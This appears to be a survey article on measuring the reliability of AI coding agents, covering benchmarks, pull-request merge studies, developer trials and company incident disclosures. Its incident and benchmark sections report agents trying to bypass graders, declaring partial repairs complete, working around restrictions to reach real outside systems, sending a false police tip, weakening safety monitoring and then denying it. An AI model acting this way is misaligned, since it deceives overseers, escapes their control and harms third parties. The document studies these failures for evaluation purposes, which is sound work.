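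The models also rank differently on the full cycle than on fixes alone. Kimi K2.5 falls from fourth on fixes to last on the full cycle, while Qwen 3.5 rises from last to fourth. The top three are within three points of each other on both measures, so their order means little. All six models predate the paper's May 2026 release, and the best agents of late 2026 may do much better.

The judge agreed with human reviewers in over 95% of cases, and it can recognise different solutions better than a fixed test can. But it still needs the human fix as a reference to detect what a solution is missing. When the researchers withheld the reference patches, the scores it gave to the code it read rose by 18.4 points.

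Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for how well its fixes ran rose from 57% on the separate task to 90% in the full cycle. Guan and colleagues think that writing tests helped the agents improve their code, which is plausible because scores for the other parts fell without the test-writing step. But in the full cycle, the judge runs the fix against the agent's own tests unless these are poor, and they may be easier to pass than the project's official tests.

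### Twenty rounds of changes to the same code

A clumsy fix may cause no problems until someone has to change that code again. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the agent has to build on its own earlier changes. In each of the 100 tasks, the agent starts from an old version of a Python project and works toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on.

In each round, one agent, the "architect", reads the tests that the code still fails and writes up to five requirements. Another, the "programmer", carries them out, and then the tests run again. This continues for up to 20 rounds, usually with the same model in both roles. If n tests pass after a round, n₀ passed at the start and n* pass in the target version, the progress is

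a = (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀)

If fewer tests pass than at the start, the formula divides by n₀ instead, so breaking every test that worked gives −1. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the progress after each round:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

When γ is above 1, later rounds count more. Suppose one agent's progress is 0.6 in all three rounds of a task and another's is 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. They tie at 0.6 when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 the second agent scores 0.77.

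The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which the agent never broke a test that had passed before. Most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, scored above 0.5. Even infrequent mistakes can produce a low rate. An agent that breaks something in one round out of 15, on average, will get through 20 rounds without a regression only 25% of the time.

The rules also made regressions more likely than in ordinary work, because they forbade the programmer to run any tests. Real agents can usually run tests and fix what they have broken before handing over the code. The regression rate therefore measures how often an agent breaks old behaviour when it has to rely on reading the code.

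The data don't establish a general trend in how regressions develop over the rounds. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and the number of tests each one affected fell for 11. But 20 coin tosses would give at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents finish the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error, which causes more but smaller breakages. That may be true of some models. Progress did slow down for models from every company, with the largest gains in the first four rounds.

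The models' ranking depends on whether early or late progress counts more. As γ rises, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fall, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rise, and Claude models hardly move. This suggests that quick progress and lasting progress are somewhat different abilities, though Chen and colleagues don't compare their ranking with one from an issue benchmark. Their results cover models up to early 2026. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, so current models would probably score higher still.

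### Work that would take a person weeks

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, in another language. Others are to build a C compiler or a working copy of the chat service Slack. Agents get two to ten hours, depending on the task.

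The largest tasks have thousands of hidden tests. For most of the copied products, another agent also clicks through the finished interface, and the lower of the two grades counts. A program therefore can't pass if its servers respond correctly but its buttons are unusable.

In the June 2026 results, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, none of the 13 model-harness combinations succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. Each combination attempted every task five times, but there are only 20 tasks. At a score of 30%, the standard error could be as high as 10 points if an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. The benchmark is therefore poor at ranking agents with similar scores. The paper doesn't compare its ranking with one from an issue benchmark.

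The benchmark is more informative about how agents fail at long tasks. The researchers had a model classify 526 failures on part of the benchmark. In 42% the submitted code didn't work, and in 31% the agent ran out of time. Nobody had told the agents how much time they had, so some of the timeouts may reflect the set-up more than the agents' ability to plan.

Agents also repeated themselves, in one run making the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code's pass rate was 41.9% in runs with little repetition and 3.2% in runs with the longest repeats. Repetition may be a sign that an agent is stuck rather than the reason it fails, but a developer can detect it in the log while the agent is still running.

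Pass rates also wouldn't show how often each model tried to bypass the grader. GPT-5.5 submitted work that attempted this in 26% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The graders rejected all 132 attempts that Desai and colleagues identified. They warn that their search can't find a bypass that leaves no trace, so the true number may be higher.

A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, so such a benchmark is unsuitable for checking every update. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page, from September 2026, describes a newer test of this kind, with 34 tasks and 20 hours allowed for each. One task is to rebuild the version-control program Git in another language.

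### Repairing a system while people use it

In all four of these tests, the program is not in live use while the agent works. When a chat service slows down, however, people keep sending messages during the repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under this condition with 20 repair tasks in running applications. Thirteen tasks are in a chat service modelled on Slack, six in business software and one in an online shop. Twelve of the 20 involve more than one fault.

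The agent can read logs and measurements but can change only a limited set of things. It has an hour to restore the service under simulated traffic. After the agent stops, the grader measures response times, errors and completed requests during three minutes of fresh traffic. The grader also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see if the repair lasts, and checks that the data are intact and that the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The attempt passes only if every check succeeds.

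Four of the ten models tested also have results on SWE-Bench Pro V2:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.6% at best | 30.7% |

Astra ranks first of the ten on Incident-Arena, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.0%. Astra leads Opus 5 by 23 points, with a standard error of about 10 points based on the paper's pass rates for each task. This is fairly good evidence that the leader on V2 is not the best choice for this work. However, the harnesses and effort settings differ between the two columns, and the Incident-Arena figures are averages over several effort levels.

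Individual figures in the paper may be unreliable because some are inconsistent. It gives the best single configuration's score as 60%, 64.3% and 65% in different places. For one task, it lists Opus 5.5 as passing all three attempts in one place and none in another.

The failures are very different from those on an issue benchmark. In 55% of the attempts with usable records, the agent took every action in the reference repair, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Of those that failed, about half did so because the service had not recovered when the agent stopped. A queue of delayed messages might still be draining, or the fault might have left duplicate records that nobody had cleaned up. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after correcting it.

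On tasks with several faults, agents also declared the work complete in 549 of the 595 attempts where they had made only part of the repair. A test that grades only diagnosis would miss such mistakes. ITBench-AA, for example, gives an agent the records of an incident and grades only whether it names the causes. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the best score on this benchmark was 46.7%, by Claude Opus 4.7, so even finding the causes was hard for the models of mid-2026.

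Letting the models think longer helped little. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could easily be due to luck, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents need to check the service under load and then stop changing a repair that works.

Even this test is simpler than a real incident. Every fault has a known repair that the researchers have tried, the agent is given a clear job, and no one else is changing the system while it works. Most of the tasks are in a single application, so the same agents could rank differently on a company's own systems.

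## What do records of agents at work show about reliability?

Agents have been changing real software in public since late 2024, and there are records of their pull requests, later repairs and accidents. Most of these records don't come from designed tests, so the tasks, users and standards for accepting code vary along with the agent.

### Half a million pull requests

For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened in 61,453 GitHub repositories by June 22, 2025. They identified the pull requests by searching for marks the agents leave, such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". OpenAI's Codex opened 90% of the pull requests within about five weeks of its release. Most later studies build on this dataset, called AIDev.

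To compare agents with people, Li and colleagues kept only popular repositories, which left 7,122 agent pull requests. Projects merged 76.8% of the human pull requests in these repositories and 38.2% to 65.3% of the agents', depending on the agent. Part of that gap is due to timing, because about 30% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent were still open when the collection ended, compared with 7% of the human ones. Counting only the pull requests that had been merged or rejected raises Copilot's merge rate from 38% to 54% and the human rate from 77% to 83%.

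Later studies found different rates for the same agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from a larger part of AIDev. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed pull requests in popular Python projects and uses a statistical model that accounts for some repositories merging more than others.

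| Agent | Li and colleagues | *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | Python projects | Python projects, adjusted for repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

Claude Code's merge rate ranges from 52.5% to 84.3%, so a merge rate means little unless we know which projects it covers. Codex leads in the unadjusted figures. Claude Code leads in the adjusted ones, but its lead over Codex isn't statistically significant.

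Merge rates also vary by the kind of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that, across agents, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. In the popular repositories Li and colleagues studied, documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of those written by people, which would by itself raise Codex's average merge rate.

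Projects often accept agents' work quickly. The median accepted pull request from Codex took 18 minutes to merge, compared with 3.9 hours for people and 17.2 hours for Copilot. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 391 Java projects, reports median merge times of 0.6 hours with agents and 9.7 hours without, even though the agents' changes were larger. These quick merges may mean that the code was easy to approve or that nobody read it closely.

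### What does a merge mean?

Agents' merge rates differ partly because people use them differently. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that Codex users tend to revise code privately and open a pull request when it is ready, while Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public. In October 2025, a website that tracks merge rates listed Codex at 86.6% and Copilot at 63.2%. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%.

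Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents (almost all from Devin) and people in five repositories. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Once approved, they were merged at about the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Many of the human pull requests were merged by their own authors without any approval.

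Airbyte, a data-transfer project, is the extreme case. Other people approved 72 of its 169 agent pull requests and 17 of its 162 human ones, while the project merged 71 of the agents' and 152 of the humans'. Agent pull requests therefore had about four times the approval rate of human ones but less than half the merge rate.

Most merges involve no independent check. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users. The users merged 95% of these themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Review is more common in popular projects, but many pull requests there still go without it. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58.2% of agent pull requests and 75.3% of human ones, so skipping review predates agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found a formal review on 24.2% of agent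 pull requests.

A recorded review may not come from a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent pull requests that received any review, 57.6% were reviewed only by AI agents. Conversely, a developer may have read every line before opening the pull request without GitHub recording it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that a developer who reviews the code of an agent they launched is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if it counts as a tool.

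### Hidden agents and easy tasks

Robbes and colleagues found that developers can switch off the line that credits an agent, and that some give the agent standing instructions never to sign its work. More than 40% of projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits. A dataset of marked pull requests therefore misses some of the agents' work, and some of that missed work ends up in its "human" comparison group.

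Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, looked for undeclared agent work in 349,156 pull requests to files that configure servers and networks. They searched every commit for traces of an agent. After excluding openly declared agents and ordinary automation, they found traces in 12.3% of the remaining pull requests. Projects merged 87.4% of this undeclared agent work and 78.9% of the human work. Within the same repository, however, undeclared agent work was 4.0 percentage points less likely to be merged than human work.

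Both results can be true if developers use agents mainly in repositories that merge nearly everything. Suppose one repository merges 95% of human pull requests and 91% of agent ones, and a stricter repository merges 60% and 56%. If nine in ten agent pull requests go to the first repository, while human pull requests are split equally, the overall merge rate is 87.5% for agents and 77.5% for people. Agents appear to do ten points better overall, although they do four points worse in each repository.

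Openly declared agents did worse still, with a gap of 8.4 points for the same kind of change in the same repository. Reviewers may judge code more harshly when they know an agent wrote it, and developers may also check their work more carefully before submitting it under their own names.

Statistical adjustment cannot fully remove the effect of people choosing which tasks to delegate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) notes that developers may give agents limited, well-specified tasks. Hua cites a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, more than half of whom could fully hand off only 0 to 20% of their work. A merge rate therefore depends on both the agent and its user's judgement about what it can handle. If a better agent leads people to delegate harder work, the rate may stay the same or fall.

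### Reverts and repairs after the merge

The later history of merged code is better evidence of reliability than the merge itself. Kraishan tracked merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each and searched for reverts, which undo an earlier change. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate.

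These rates look high, possibly because of the method. Kraishan searched the later history of the file that each pull request changed most and flagged any commit whose message looked like a revert. Such a commit could have undone somebody else's change to the same file. Hua required the revert to name the pull request and found only 18 such reverts within 30 days in a sample of about 15,000 pull requests. Most of the sampled pull requests were in developers' own repositories, where people may fix a mistake without a formal revert. Codex's low rate could also come from its many documentation changes.

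Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, measured repairs more carefully. For each merged pull request, they looked for a bug fix within 30 days that changed one of the same files. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to compare the two changes and determine whether the later one repaired the earlier one. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one, so the first step alone would have made the failure rate look about five times as high.

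Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of people's needed a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues rechecked a sample of the fixes the model had confirmed and agreed with 90% of them. They don't report how many real fixes the method missed, and it can't detect fixes that developers made without a pull request.

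Busy developers complicate this comparison, because someone who returns to the code every day will find more bugs in it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested for this inside one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which is unrelated to fixing defects. The difference between the two was 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

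That study couldn't check whether a fix concerned the earlier change, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did check, so it doesn't refute their result. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people, and found that the agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often. Merged agent code in 2025 probably needed repair between 1 and 1.5 times as often as human code. That is a much smaller difference than you would expect from the merge rates, but it covers only changes that had already passed whatever selection and review there was. Nearly all of this evidence also predates the models of 2026.

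### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

A sudden change of model lets researchers compare two models while the developers and projects stay the same. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, and access returned on July 1. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua tracked 297 of these users and a control group of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

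The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change among the Fable 5 users. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades in 2026, comparing each developer's pull requests in the week before and the week after switching. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), and the share with a failed automated check barely changed.

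The result is a good reason not to treat a benchmark gain as a gain in finished work, but it is weaker evidence that the better model was no more reliable. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a perfect model could have added only 7.3 points. An increase of 4.3 points, the upper end of the interval, would mean that Fable 5 prevented more than half of the failures to merge. Developers also nearly always merged their own work, so a pull request with a subtle bug they didn't notice would count as a success with either model.

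The number of merged pull requests per week has no such ceiling. Developers who upgraded had 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible. The data also don't show whether developers spent less time on each change.

Hua favours the explanation that people mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. The high merge rates fit this explanation, as does the users' behaviour once they could choose again. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of their model-labelled pull requests during its first three days but only 27% during the two weeks after it returned, though price or usage limits may have contributed to the drop.

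### Trials of developers with and without AI

A randomised trial assigns AI use to people or tasks by chance, so the easy tasks are unlikely to end up mostly on one side. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers, as Fortune reported. The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. They used tools such as Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Tools Underperform in Field Study with Experienced Developers* (2025). Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

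That trial is now dated because the tools were weaker and the developers worked alongside them instead of handing over whole tasks. It still shows that people can be wrong about whether they are working faster or slower.

METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, but the interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

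METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving, however carefully the researchers randomise. This selection bias therefore probably makes AI look less useful than it is, and METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound for these developers. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made the bias worse.

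Measuring the time spent on each task has also become harder. Developers often start an agent and do something else while it runs, so a recorded hour may cover work on two tasks. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. Assigning developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would probably deter even more of them from joining.

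*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies and reports that those with AI completed 26% more tasks. The AI they used suggests the next lines of code and is not an agent. A Stanford trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, finished in August 2026 and examines which skills make a developer effective when AI writes the code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures in the research on AI and developer productivity, though a typical study uses five of them. It concludes that AI can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer.

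Even a perfect trial of speed would reveal little about reliability, because an agent's mistake adds to the measured time only if the developer notices and repairs it. Some of METR's participants said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) says in its subtitle that coding agents "improve productivity but harm understanding", so developers who use them may also become worse at noticing mistakes.

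### Incidents that companies have disclosed

Pull requests and trials rarely show the worst failures, such as an agent breaking into a computer it had no permission to use. Most evidence of such failures comes from the companies that make the agents.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet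 access for its internal evaluations.

One of these actions was a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. OpenAI later described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so.

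These reports show that such failures happen and what developers should guard against. They don't show how often the failures happen, because the companies publish the cases without the number of tasks in which they could have occurred. An agent with nineteen failures would be unusable for most work if it had attempted a thousand tasks, but safer than most employees if it had attempted a billion. Readers also can't use the lists to rank the companies, because a company that searches harder will find more failures.

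Delays in detection distort the trend too. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. That could mean the agents improved over the summer, or that OpenAI had not yet found the later cases.

An incident rate can mislead if its denominator includes tests in which the incident couldn't have happened. Axios reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests after the July incidents. Dividing a handful of break-ins by 141,000 gives a few per hundred thousand. But a model can break into an outside system only from a test with an outside connection, so the denominator should include only those tests. There could be far fewer of them, which would make the rate far higher.

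Anthropic has since tried to shorten the delay. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model probing or trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found models making use of faulty settings, though none had compromised an outside system as a result. Better monitoring should reduce harm but increase the number of recorded incidents.

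### Failures per thousand delegated tasks

A company deciding how much work to delegate to an agent needs to know how often tasks go wrong, how badly, and with which version of the agent. Some published figures provide part of this information. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed repairs at a rate of 45 per thousand merged agent pull requests, but they don't grade the repairs by severity or say which model wrote the code. Their figure also excludes tasks that never led to a merge.

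Anthropic has published rates for its most serious concerns about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without permission in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce a hundred of them in one task. For tasks of that length, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to ten tasks per thousand, or far fewer if the violations cluster in a few tasks. The figures exclude ordinary bugs and anything the monitoring missed.

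A useful measure of reliability would start with every task users give an agent, including those they abandon. Because users don't report every failure, someone would have to inspect a random sample of the results. They would also have to check the sample again later, since in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, only half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

Severity needs its own rows, because a total can hide the failures that matter most. With invented numbers, the count for an upgrade might look like this:

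| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices and corrects the result | 60 | 35 |
| The fault reaches customers, but the team can undo it | 5 | 4 |
| The agent destroys data, leaks a secret or exceeds its permissions | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 65.5 | 40.5 |

The new version fails 38% less often overall but causes three times as many of the worst failures. A team that looked only at the overall failure rate would miss that increase and release the new version.

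The two versions also have to be given similar tasks, or the new one may look worse because people trust it with harder ones. Developers who already run A/B tests could make this comparison by counting failures in both groups. Outsiders can't make it from GitHub, because Hua estimates that only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description.

Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures requires large samples. A team would need to check roughly 12,000 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.5 to 1.5 at the usual 5% threshold. Few customers delegate that many tasks between updates, but the companies that sell the most popular agents handle far more and already have the logs.
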